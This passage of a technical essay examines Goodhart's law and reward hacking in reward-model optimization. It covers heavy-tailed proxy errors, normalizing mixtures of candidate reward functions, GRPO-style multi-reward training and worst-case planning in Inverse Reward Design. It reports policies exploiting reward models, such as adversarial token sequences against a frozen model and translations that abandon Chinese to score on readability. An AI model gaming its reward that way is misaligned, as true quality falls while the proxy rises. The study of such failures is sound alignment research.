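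Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality falls when a policy optimizes a small reward model too hard, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, since a policy that seeks high error may also produce text that people dislike. They show that without independence, light tails don't guarantee that true quality keeps rising. Suppose the true value V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Although the error averages zero for every value of V, the easiest way to get a very high total of V and error is a large error on a state where V lies between −1 and 1. As the threshold for the total rises, the average true value therefore settles at no more than 1.

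Dependence between the goal and the error can do even more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that maximizing the sum of the two can push the average goal toward minus infinity, even when the goal has variance 1 and the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal. In the construction, the error's tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse, with a power-law exponent that falls from 5 at the best value toward 4 at very bad ones. The most extreme totals therefore come from terrible states with enormous errors. The theorem holds however small the error's variance is, so a designer can't rule out this outcome by measuring a candidate's average squared error in training.

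Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in newer reward models. They used six leading reward models to score answers to math and programming problems that a program can check, with 10,000 generated answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but in most settings the scores of wrong answers varied more. As the number of answers to choose from increased, some of the reward models picked better answers at first and then worse ones.

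Their explanation is a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If correct and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, and the wrong answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, the wrong answers catch up at around

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹. Raising the wrong answers' spread from 1.1 to 1.25 lowers n* to about 3,000. So a moderate difference in spread can be enough even when every tail is normal. Normalizing the reward model doesn't change n*, because it divides the gaps in means and spreads by the same number.

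Zhang and colleagues deliberately made a reward heavy-tailed. They trained a small language model on a reward raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with its sign preserved, and measured quality with a stronger reward model. The transformation keeps outputs in the same order, so best-of-n with this one reward model would choose the same output as before. But it changes averages, and therefore what training with a KL penalty favors. With the transformed rewards, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

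In a second experiment, a policy learned to attack a frozen reward model with token sequences that didn't have to be meaningful. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and scores from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. The frozen reward model is of a type that Zhang and colleagues describe as usually light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Tails measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the tails an optimizer will find.

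### Whether a mixture is safer than a single proxy

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong argued that an agent can avoid Goodhart's law by representing its uncertainty about the reward function, as a mixture of several possible goals does, instead of assuming a single one. Abram Demski's main objection, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, is the one given earlier, that a mixture of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy, even if it withstands more optimization.

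Demski accepts that maximizing expected value is best if the probabilities are correct. If the true reward function was drawn at random from the agent's distribution, extreme cases included, no other policy does better on average. The same holds if the distribution exactly expresses someone's uncertainty. But an agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so its explicit list of hypotheses will simplify both the process that produced the true reward function and the person's uncertainty.

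Proofs that Bayesian learning works well often rely on a weaker assumption called *realizability*, that at least one hypothesis on the list is exactly true. If none is, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth as evidence comes in and never settle. For the cleaning robot, realizability means that one of the candidates matches the owner's actual wishes in every state, including states with y = 1, and good agreement on the training data doesn't show this.

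A related worry is calibration, the requirement that estimates not be wrong in a predictable direction. Demski gives the example of a system in which options scored above 0.99 have an average true value of 0.5. A calibrated learner would lower those scores, so an option scored 0.989 might move to the top. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this correction unless realizability holds. Calibration is also limited because it depends on having seen many similar scores, and the highest-scoring options an optimizer finds are by nature rare.

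#### Why a credence below one half guarantees nothing

Even if the true reward function is on the list, the optimal plan for the mixture can get the lowest possible score on it. Suppose every candidate's score runs from 0 to 1 over the available plans, and the true candidate has credence w. The plan that is best for the true candidate has a mixture score of at least w. A plan that scores u on the true candidate has a mixture score of at most wu + (1 − w), reached if it scores 1 on all the others. The optimizer will choose this plan over the first only if wu + (1 − w) is at least w, so u must be at least 2 − 1/w.

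If the true candidate has weight w = 0.95, the chosen plan is guaranteed to score at least about 0.95 on it. With w = 0.6, the guarantee falls to one third. At w = 0.5 or below, there is no guarantee, and the plan may be the worst possible one for the true candidate. Demski calls this a first-pass, worst-case analysis, and expects real candidates to overlap enough for the plan to score better than these bounds.

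The threshold of one half also depends on every candidate having the same range. Normalizing on training data gives the candidates the same spread there, but their ranges in new states can differ by any factor. If the other candidates can together gain R times as much as the true one can lose, the true candidate needs a credence above R/(1 + R) to be safe. When R is 100, that threshold is about 99%, which is higher than the robot's 95% credence in A.

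#### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary. In his own research, he defines the desired utility function as the output of a specified process that starts from human preferences, so the list of candidates includes it by definition, but the list must be enormous. Demski replies that methods that don't assume the list contains a true hypothesis may be more robust, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function.

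Armstrong's second reply is that the half-credence argument assumes true utility is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it. If human values are fragile, meaning that losing any one key ingredient does great harm, then devoting a small amount of resources to that ingredient prevents a large loss. An agent that knows this will do so even for a candidate in which it has modest credence.

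*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* works through a case of this kind. An agent has a budget of 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows five variables that people care about, and that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which ones. If its target is the average of the five known variables, it spends the whole budget on them. If its target is the average of all 105 variables that matter, it also spends some on the unknown ones, but almost nothing on "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as many units to raise.

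If the target is instead the *lowest* of the 105, the agent's behavior depends on how many variables are stiff. With only a few, it gambles that people don't care about any of them. With 40, at least one almost certainly matters, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables. In both cases it maximizes ordinary expected utility. It is cautious because, under its utility function, neglecting one important variable ruins the outcome.

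Diminishing returns have a similar effect on the normalized mixture. With linear rewards, the robot spent all four units of effort on furniture. If each candidate's reward is instead the square root of its normalized score, M becomes 0.95√x + 0.05√(100y), or 0.95√x + 0.5√y, and the robot spends about 78% of its effort on dirt and 22% on furniture. The square root reduces candidate B's factor of 100 to a factor of 10 and makes the first unit of effort on either task the most valuable.

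This answer requires the designer to know how quickly returns diminish. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* objected that this rate is hard to infer and that, if the agent averages over several possible rates, the functions that level off most slowly will probably dominate. Armstrong replied that one should renormalize those functions to prevent this. But the result then depends again on how the designer sets the scale.

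In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong sorts variables into those that add value roughly in proportion to their amount, those that a good outcome requires, and those that are disastrous when negative, such as suffering. If the agent knows that n of N possible variables are indispensable but not which, letting any one of the N go negative reduces its expected utility by a fraction n/N. If 100 of 1,000 are indispensable, the loss is 10%, which is enough to deter the agent unless it gains a lot in return. Armstrong concedes that Goodhart's law remains a problem if the designer omits a variable or puts it in the wrong group, but he thinks that getting a constant factor wrong tends to matter little compared with the much steeper penalties for losing something essential.

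The constant factor in a normalized mixture is uncertain. Armstrong's point holds if the candidates include those steep penalties, because an ordinary benefit multiplied by 100 may still not outweigh an essential loss. It doesn't hold for M = 0.95x + 5y, where both terms are linear and the factor of 100 changes which plan scores higher.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong expects an agent with many candidate reward functions to direct its effort toward those that are easy to optimize and not too unlikely, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. These include reward functions that reach extremely high values in unforeseen situations. He says normalizing all the reward functions removes this problem entirely, although every standard method introduces small distortions of its own.

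Whether that is right depends on which scores the normalization uses. If it uses the scores an optimizer could achieve in the new situation, an easy candidate no longer has an advantage. Normalizing on training data instead uses the scores that occurred there, which can be a poor guide to what an optimizer could achieve. Both candidates in the Student example have unit variance, yet the one that can reach extreme scores still dominates. For B, which barely varied in training, normalization even creates the advantage.

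In the comments on Demski's essay, one commenter argued that if any plausible reward function gives a plan a very low score, the agent has a powerful reason to ask people about it first. Demski replied that the incentive to ask must have a limit, or the agent would use unlimited resources to learn ever finer details of human preferences. At some point, the available evidence may be unable to separate the remaining candidates, and the agent will then optimize their mixture at full power. A designer who relies on questions therefore needs the answers to separate the candidates before the agent can reach states where they differ greatly.

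*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximizes a proxy for human preferences. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. An agent with limited capabilities can improve on present-day outcomes using a proxy with much less information. This agrees with Demski's intuition that better knowledge of the goal justifies more optimization, but not an unlimited amount.

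### Whether domination is a mistake

An agent should sometimes act on an unlikely hypothesis. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pipe behind the owner's cabinet is leaking, in which case moving the cabinet would prevent $100 of damage. There is a 95% chance that the pipe is sound and the robot should keep cleaning, which is worth $3. Moving the cabinet has an expected value of $5, compared with $2.85 for cleaning, so the robot should move the cabinet even though the pipe is probably sound.

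These are the same numbers as in the earlier choice between removing three standard deviations of dirt and shifting the furniture by one unit, but now they are in dollars. A dollar lost to a leak matters as much to the owner as a dollar's worth of cleaning. If the candidates' scores express real stakes on a shared scale, expected value requires the agent to follow the high-stakes candidate, and a rule that prevented this would be a mistake.

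Real stakes can also be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose returns include rare, enormous gains and losses. Clipping the agent's reward to a fixed range would make the reward light-tailed, but would also remove the agent's incentive to avoid ruin. The theorem about heavy-tailed error doesn't apply to extreme scores that are correct.

The argument from expected value requires the candidates to share a scale. Decision theory normally leaves a utility function's unit arbitrary, as Neth notes, so it doesn't determine how many units of one candidate equal one unit of another. Normalizing on training data sets this exchange rate, but the aim of giving each candidate equal say justifies that rate only to the extent that the sample is representative.

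Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* offers another possible defense of letting one candidate determine the whole policy. In its example, one reward function rewards a robot for standing on the left square, and the other rewards it for standing on the right. The robot is slightly more confident in the first, so it goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong argues that this policy is best even by the second reward function's standard, judged before anyone knows which of the two will get the higher credence. Each has an even chance of being the favorite, and walking back and forth would waste time between the squares.

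The defense relies on a symmetry in which both reward functions are equally likely to come out ahead and equally easy to satisfy. Armstrong notes that it fails if the ideal reward function tends to get a low credence, for instance because it is complicated and the agent favors simple hypotheses. A training-based scale also breaks the symmetry. A candidate whose feature barely varied in the training flats will have the advantage in every cluttered house, and a designer can predict this from the training data and a guess about the new houses.

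A designer who isn't sure which situation applies can ask what would happen if the training sample had been different. Suppose the training flats had contained more furniture, so that y had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The owner's wishes are the same, but normalizing now multiplies B by 10 instead of 100, and the mixture becomes 0.95x + 0.5y. Shifting the furniture by one unit scores 0.5, while removing three standard deviations more dirt than average still scores 2.85. The robot therefore goes back to cleaning, which shows that B dominated because of the choice of flats.

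The same change affects an even mixture of A and C much less, where C is x + 10y. In the mixture, one unit of y is worth about 5 units of x with the original flats and about 4 with the more furnished ones. Most of the weight on y comes from C's assumption that the owner values one unit of y as much as 10 units of x, so choosing better training flats would not remove it.

Even with a shared scale and honest credences, an optimizer that follows the high-stakes candidate goes to the states where that candidate's score is highest, and often nobody has checked the score there. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) observe in *Best-of-Tails* that as n grows, best-of-n relies increasingly on the extreme tail of the reward distribution, where scores can systematically overstate true quality. *Embedded Agency* asks whether a prior can anticipate the problems with proposals that someone has optimized to look good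 to that prior. The 5% chance of a leak is a sound reason to move the cabinet if the estimate comes from a plumber's records of similar pipes, but a much weaker one if the robot searched ten million possible hazards and reported the one with the largest estimated damage.

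## Recomputing or limiting the scale for new states

Candidate B = y gets a coefficient of 5 in the mixture because y barely varied in the training flats. A designer who expects cluttered houses can measure B's spread on other states, or limit how much dividing by the spread magnifies B's scores. Either change lowers B's influence, but each has a drawback.

### Adding new states to the sample

Suppose the designer adds states from cluttered houses to the training sample before measuring the spreads. In these states, y has a standard deviation of 1 and x varies as before. The designer needs no human judgments for this, because it only requires running the candidates on the new states. A's coefficient stays at 0.95, while B's depends on how many new states the sample contains.

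| Share of new states in the sample | Spread of y | Coefficient on y in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 0.014 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.033 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.05 |

When the new states' share is only 1%, they supply about 99% of the variance of y. A small share also had a large effect in the earlier example with the designer's prior.

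Suppose the robot has two options, one with x = 2 and y = 0 and the other with x = 0 and y = 1. On the original scale they score 1.9 and 5, so the robot shifts the furniture. If the designer recomputes the scale entirely from new states, they score 1.9 and 0.05, so it cleans. The choice flips once new states make up about 0.06% of the sample, even though the robot has learned nothing about what its owner wants and its credences are still 95% and 5%.

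If the designer makes this change once, before the robot starts work, it may correct an unrepresentative sample and bring the scale closer to the fixed prior that the equal-say argument requires. But a robot that keeps updating its scale can make trades that leave it worse off. On the original scale, it would give up 5 units of x for one unit of y, since it loses 4.75 and gains 5. After the full update, it would give that unit of y back for 0.06 units of x, since it loses 0.05 and gains 0.057. It ends up with the same y as before and 4.94 fewer units of x, which is worse under A and no better under B.

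Recomputing can also erase differences that should matter. In the earlier leaking-pipe example, moving the cabinet for a 5% chance of preventing $100 of damage was better than cleaning. If the designer rescales the two candidates on just these two plans, the plans' scores differ by exactly 2 standard deviations under each candidate. The robot then cleans, and it would still clean if the leak threatened a million dollars of damage. In the even mixture of A and C = x + 10y, recomputing similarly lowers the value of one unit of y from about 5 units of x to about 0.9, although it is worth 10 under C.

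### Variance over the actions open to an agent

Ecoffet and Lehman had to choose a sample when they turned equal say into a reinforcement learning algorithm, which they call *variance voting*. An agent that acts step by step has no single list of options, so their algorithm works with Q_i(s, a), the total future reward under theory i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its actual policy. If k actions are available and μ_i(s) is their average value, then

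σ_i² = average over visited states s of (1/k) Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))²

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ w_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + 0.000001)

The inner sum covers every action available in a state, including actions the agent never takes. The outer average covers the states the agent visits under its current policy. If the robot can shift the furniture in those states, B's spread reflects that move even if the robot has never made it, whereas a sample of visited states alone would not.

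The formula comes from an imagined election in which every theory gets the same budget, a vote uses up its square from the budget, and each theory's votes must be a rescaled copy of its real values. The largest multiplier the budget allows is then 1/σ_i. The derivation assumes that the votes don't affect which states the agent visits, which is rarely true when the agent controls its own path.

In one of their experiments, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. The utilitarian theory scores each outcome by the number of people harmed, and the deontological theory gives −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. The researchers then added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 under the first theory and −10 under the second. The agent never chose this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously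 diverted the trolley.

A simplified version with a single decision and X equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10 shows why. Without the doomsday action, the theories' spreads are about 2.6 and 0.5, and the agent saves ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. Adding the doomsday action raises the spreads to about 140 and 4.5, and the required credence to 78%.

Deleting actions that every theory rejects would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory favoring doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would keep the action in the set. They also tested a system in which each theory allocates its voting budget strategically. The doomsday action didn't affect this system, but in a single trolley decision the theory with the higher credence determined the choice regardless of how many lives were at stake.

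The scale also depends on the policy, so the agent may never settle on one. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a counterexample in which two theories have equal credence and opposite preferences between two branches, each worth 100 points. The branch that is better under theory 2 leads to a further choice that matters more under theory 2 than under theory 1. When the agent takes that branch, theory 2's variance is 1,300 and theory 1's is 1,252. Dividing by the larger spread shrinks theory 2's scores slightly more, so the agent switches branches. The other branch is the mirror image, so the agent switches back and forth forever. A policy that picks each branch half the time would be stable. The variances did settle in Ecoffet and Lehman's small grid worlds.

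### Scaling by what the agent could achieve

Normalization can also use the returns that policies can achieve under a candidate in the new situation. V_i(π) is the expected return of policy π under candidate i. *Range normalization* divides the candidate by the difference between the highest and lowest V_i among available policies. *Mean-max normalization* divides it by the difference between the highest V_i and the V_i of a policy chosen at random.

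In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Stuart Armstrong interprets the range and the mean-max gap as amounts of utility someone would pay to control decisions. The range is the most they would pay to take over from an enemy who would make the worst possible decisions. The mean-max gap is the most they would pay to take over from a random chooser. He notes that variance doesn't fit this interpretation because it depends on squared utilities.

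Suppose the robot again has four units of effort, and each unit raises x or y by 1, starting from 0. Both candidates then range from 0 to 4. After range normalization, A can add at most 0.95 to the mixture and B at most 0.05, so the robot spends all its effort on dirt. If a larger house let it raise y to 400, B could still add at most 0.05. Range normalization over the available plans therefore restores the earlier guarantee that a candidate with 95% credence keeps at least about 95% of its range.

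The weakness of dividing by the range is its sensitivity to the lowest value. Suppose the robot could also flood the flat, which gives x = −1000 and leaves y unchanged. A's range is now 1,004, so four units of dirt add less than 0.004 to the mixture, while four units of furniture still add 0.05. The robot works on the furniture because of a flood it would never cause. Mean-max normalization is less sensitive to the lowest value. If a random policy floods the flat 1% of the time and otherwise averages 2 on each candidate, A's mean-max gap is about 12 and B's is 2. Four units of dirt then add about 0.32 and four units of furniture add 0.1, so the robot cleans.

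Both methods require the agent to know how the new environment responds to its actions and to find the best policy for each candidate separately. Range normalization also needs the worst policy, and mean-max needs a probability distribution over policies. If the search for B's best policy never gets y above 0.01, the agent divides B by a number about that small and recreates the original problem. A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raised a related objection that methods which enumerate policies are often impractical or open to adversarial enumeration. The commenter thought variance was probably the best choice for an agent that can only sample.

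That post, which Armstrong wrote about research he did with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, compares the methods when each takes its statistics over the agent's policies. Irrelevant options like the doomsday action can affect all of the methods. But if the robot can carry out the same plan with either of two identical arms, counting the plan twice changes the mean and the variance but not the range.

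Variance normalization is also sensitive to irrelevant information. Suppose the robot will be sent to one of two flats with equal probability, and that A's reward depends only on a yes-or-no choice in the first flat and B's only on one in the second. If a note in the second flat may be in blue or black ink, the robot can choose differently in each case. B's value for a policy is then an average over two separate choices, so its standard deviation over all policies falls by a factor of √2. Normalizing by variance therefore raises B's weight by 41%, even though the ink color is irrelevant to both candidates. The range and the mean-max gap don't change. Armstrong considers this a serious worry, because an agent can't ignore variables that every candidate treats as irrelevant. He found mean-max the most appealing method, but concluded that range normalization, which he calls the "dumbest" of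 them, has the best formal properties.

By 2019 he had several objections to the random policy in mean-max. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he asks whether "random" refers to the agent's outputs or to the outcomes. If it refers to outputs, an option with a shorter name is more likely to come up. It is also unclear how to count an option that leads to twenty further choices, and a random policy includes actions that make no sense under any candidate.

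His replacement, the "random dictator", picks one candidate at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follows that candidate's best policy. He then divides each candidate by the gap between the reward its best policy earns and the reward the random dictator earns on average. For the robot with four units of effort, the random dictator averages 3.8 on A and 0.2 on B, so the gaps are 0.2 and 3.8. Dividing by these gaps and multiplying by the credences makes a unit of x worth 361 times as much as a unit of y, although the credences are only 19 to 1. Armstrong noticed this double counting, in which a likely candidate gets more weight both from its higher credence and from its smaller gap. The fixes he considered all made the result change abruptly in some cases.

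A commenter on that post raised a problem about timing. Suppose an agent normalizes average and total utilitarianism before it learns how large the universe is. If the universe turns out larger than expected, almost all the agent's effort goes to total utilitarianism, and if it turns out smaller, almost none does. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, but then total utilitarianism gets less weight the more lives are at stake. The cleaning robot faces the same choice. If it fixes its scale before learning that a house is cluttered, B gains influence from that fact alone. If it waits until afterward, the scale won't reflect any increase in what is at stake for B.

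Another commenter proposed avoiding far-fetched outcomes by making one extra dollar equally valuable under every theory. This relies on choices close to the present situation, but a theory under which extra money has almost no value would get an enormous weight, as B does when its training spread is close to zero. The commenter also found a feedback loop. If a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money the agent spends on it, spending less raises the value of the next dollar, which lowers the theory's weight, so the agent spends even less and, in the limit, nothing.

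### Floors and caps

A designer who can't predict the new situation can still limit how much the division magnifies small differences, for example by dividing each candidate by its spread or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.1, B's coefficient in the mixture falls from 5 to 0.5, and with a minimum of 1 it falls to 0.05. Either minimum makes the robot choose x = 2 over y = 1.

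However, the effect of the minimum depends on the choice of units, which normalization was supposed to make irrelevant. If the designer records the same furniture distances in units a hundred times smaller, y's spread becomes 1 and a minimum of 0.1 has no effect. A minimum also reduces the influence of candidates that vary little for good reason. For the earlier penalty on rare breakages, a minimum of 0.1 shrinks the normalized size from about 100 to 10. With 5% credence in that penalty, the robot would now accept a breakage in exchange for about half a standard deviation more dirt.

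The constants that published algorithms add to the standard deviation, such as the 0.0001 in sample code from Ichihara and colleagues, are too small for this purpose. A larger minimum would also limit noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when an algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt, the error in its training updates has a lower bound proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. Halving the standard deviation while the noise stays the same therefore quadruples the bound.

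*Clipping* keeps the scale and limits the normalized scores. If the designer replaces every score above 3 with 3 and every score below −3 with −3, B can add at most 0.15 to the mixture. On training data with normally distributed scores, this affects only about 0.3% of states. But all scores beyond a limit become equal, so the robot treats y = 0.03 and y = 10 as equally good under B, and a breakage counts for 3 units instead of 100. Clipping also limits A, so once the robot has removed three standard deviations more dirt than average, further cleaning doesn't raise A's score and only B affects what the robot does next.

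A smooth curve preserves the order of the scores and shrinks the gaps between scores at the extremes. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such transformations of a single reward model. They trained a small Gemma model and had another language model compare its answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, corrected for answer length.

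| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean and divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67% |
| Apply a sigmoid to the difference from a reference answer's reward | 71% |

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−d)), is the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier, where d is the difference in reward. Its value always lies between 0 and 1.

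Clipping probably failed because its upper limit rose with the running mean as the policy found answers with higher rewards. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the damage in another of the paper's tests. The sigmoid had a smaller effect with a different training algorithm. The experiment shows that standardizing a reward doesn't stop a policy from exploiting it. Because it used only one reward model, it doesn't test whether one candidate comes to dominate others.

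In a mixture, the sigmoid would cap each candidate's contribution at its credence. With an average training state as the reference, applying the sigmoid to A and to normalized B raises the mixture by about 0.36 for x = 2 and by 0.025 for y = 1, so the robot cleans. But A also levels off. Going from x = 5 to x = 6 adds only 0.004, so the robot would then shift the furniture instead.

### Scales that change during training

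Several recent methods for training language models recompute the scale continually. They modify *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If there are several rewards, standard GRPO adds them first and normalizes only the total.

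MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues introduced in September 2025, normalizes each of the K rewards before adding them:

advantage = Σ (R_i − group mean of R_i) / (group standard deviation of R_i)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale. Ichihara and colleagues also trained a Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. Standard GRPO raised the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, because these scored well on readability. With MO-GRPO, the share was 5.6%. When the researchers added a penalty for writing in the wrong language, the shares were 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, so correcting the faulty reward helped more than rescaling it.

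Equal scaling can also prevent progress on conflicting rewards. In an instruction-following task, one reward came from a model that tends to favor long answers, and the other penalized answers whose length differed from a reference. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when two objectives conflict and both matter.

They also tried a frozen scale, measuring each reward's mean and variance once, on translation data from 2021, and using those numbers throughout training. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO showed reward hacking, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. The result is encouraging for normalization on training data, but the shift was mild. In their 2024 data, the Llama model's accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.047 for speech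 and 0.093 for social media, a spread ratio of about 2, compared with 100 for candidate B. They warn that even twofold differences could make training with a frozen scale unstable.

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, normalizes each reward separately, multiplies it by a weight w_i, adds the results, and normalizes the sum again over the whole batch of prompts. The second normalization keeps the advantage from growing with the number of rewards. Normalizing the rewards separately also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests, GRPO gives the other the same advantage, 0.71, whether it passes one test or both. Before the second normalization, GDPO gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

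In a task about calling software tools, GDPO raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy to 32.8%, and GRPO raised it to 30.2%. Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On one benchmark, the model had 29.8% accuracy before training and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of answers. After training with GDPO, it had 29.4% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of answers. After training with GRPO, it had 23.1% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 10.8%.

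The weights did not reliably control the outcome. On a larger model, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, with little effect on how often answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to length being much easier to optimize than correctness. The normalization may contribute, because it magnifies any remaining variation. In a group of 16 answers, an answer that is too long scores about −1 on the normalized length reward if half the group is too long, but −3.75 if it is the only one. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%. A designer who uses credences as weights therefore can't assume that a candidate with 5% credence will have 5% of the influence on the trained policy.

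The same arithmetic limits how much one extreme answer can gain. No score in a group of 16 can lie more than 3.75 standard deviations from the group's mean, so B could add at most 0.19 to any answer before the batch normalization. Recomputing the scale for each group therefore works like a cap, and like a cap it discards information about how extreme the answer was.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, a paper from May, took a different approach. They replace each weight w_i with

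w_i σ_i / Σ w_j σ_j

where σ_i is the reward's standard deviation within the group. They describe this as giving more weight to rewards with a stronger learning signal. But each normalized reward already contains a division by σ_i, so the two cancel:

advantage = Σ w_i (R_i − group mean of R_i) / Σ w_j σ_j

The rewards again have the same relative influence as in the raw weighted sum. Only the denominator differs from GRPO's, and it is at least as large because the standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations. The training updates are therefore never larger than GRPO's. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also keeps the raw total and changes only the denominator, so that a reward with large values doesn't dominate it.

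The table shows the coefficient on y after applying three of these methods to A and B and rescaling each result so that x has a coefficient of 0.95.

| Method | Group with little variation in y (spread 0.01) | Group with much variation in y (spread 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the raw weighted sum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GDPO | 5 | 0.05 |
| DVAO | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DVAO avoids magnifying B only by relying on the rewards' raw units. That was reasonable in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, where every reward ran from 0 to 1. On five mathematics benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% accuracy with DVAO and kept 99.9% of answers within the length limit. Adding the raw rewards gave 39.0% and 96.4%, and adding separately normalized rewards gave 38.8% and 96.2%. GDPO reached only 13.4% accuracy, below the untrained model's 25.8%. According to the paper, GDPO differs from adding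 separately normalized rewards only in its batch step, so giving the rewards equal spread probably didn't cause this failure. GDPO did much better on tool use, where a 3-billion-parameter model reached 52.7% accuracy with GDPO and 56.7% with DVAO.

All these methods balance objectives that the designer knows they want. A translation should be accurate and readable, and a correct answer should also be short, so a policy that improves every reward a little is a success. When the rewards are rival hypotheses about a single goal, a policy that improves all of them a little may be a poor compromise when judged by the correct one. None of the three papers tests that case. Ichihara and colleagues mention that the weights in MO-GRPO could represent confidence in each reward model, but leave the idea to future work.

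## Cautious ways to combine candidates and limits on optimization

Most of the methods so far add the candidates' scores and differ only in how they scale them. A designer can also replace the sum with a more cautious rule, or keep the sum and limit how far the optimizer may stray from familiar behavior.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose an alternative to the sum. They consider a designer who writes a reward function, watches how a robot behaves with it in some training environments, and revises it until the behavior looks right. Nobody has tested the finished function anywhere else, so they treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, not a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given function if the behavior it produces in training scores well under the true reward. Given the function the designer wrote,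 Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The robot should arrive quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 5% lava. Every reward in the model is a weighted sum of terrain features. Because no path in training crosses lava, the designer's function gives the robot no information about the weight on lava, and the robot's beliefs about that weight stay the same as its prior.

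Representing this uncertainty doesn't make a robot cautious if it maximizes expected reward, because it acts as if the average weight were the true one. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the average weight on lava is zero, and the robot drives through lava whenever that shortens its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of possible weights from the distribution and had the robot plan for the *worst case*. The robot scored each path by the lowest reward that any sampled set of weights gave it, then took the path with the highest score. Some of the sampled weights penalized lava heavily, so the robot went around it.

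In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the designer's function literally may head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize. The hardest versions have no lava feature, and the robot gets only 50 numbers for each square. Worst-case planning still helped there, but every method did much worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference problem, because the labels are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. It had to find weights that matched the behavior from training and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

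Taking the minimum separately at each step of the path worked much better than taking one minimum for the whole path. A single minimum relies on one sampled set of weights to penalize every dangerous terrain, while taking the minimum at each step allows different samples to penalize different terrains.

### Why the worst case needs a common zero

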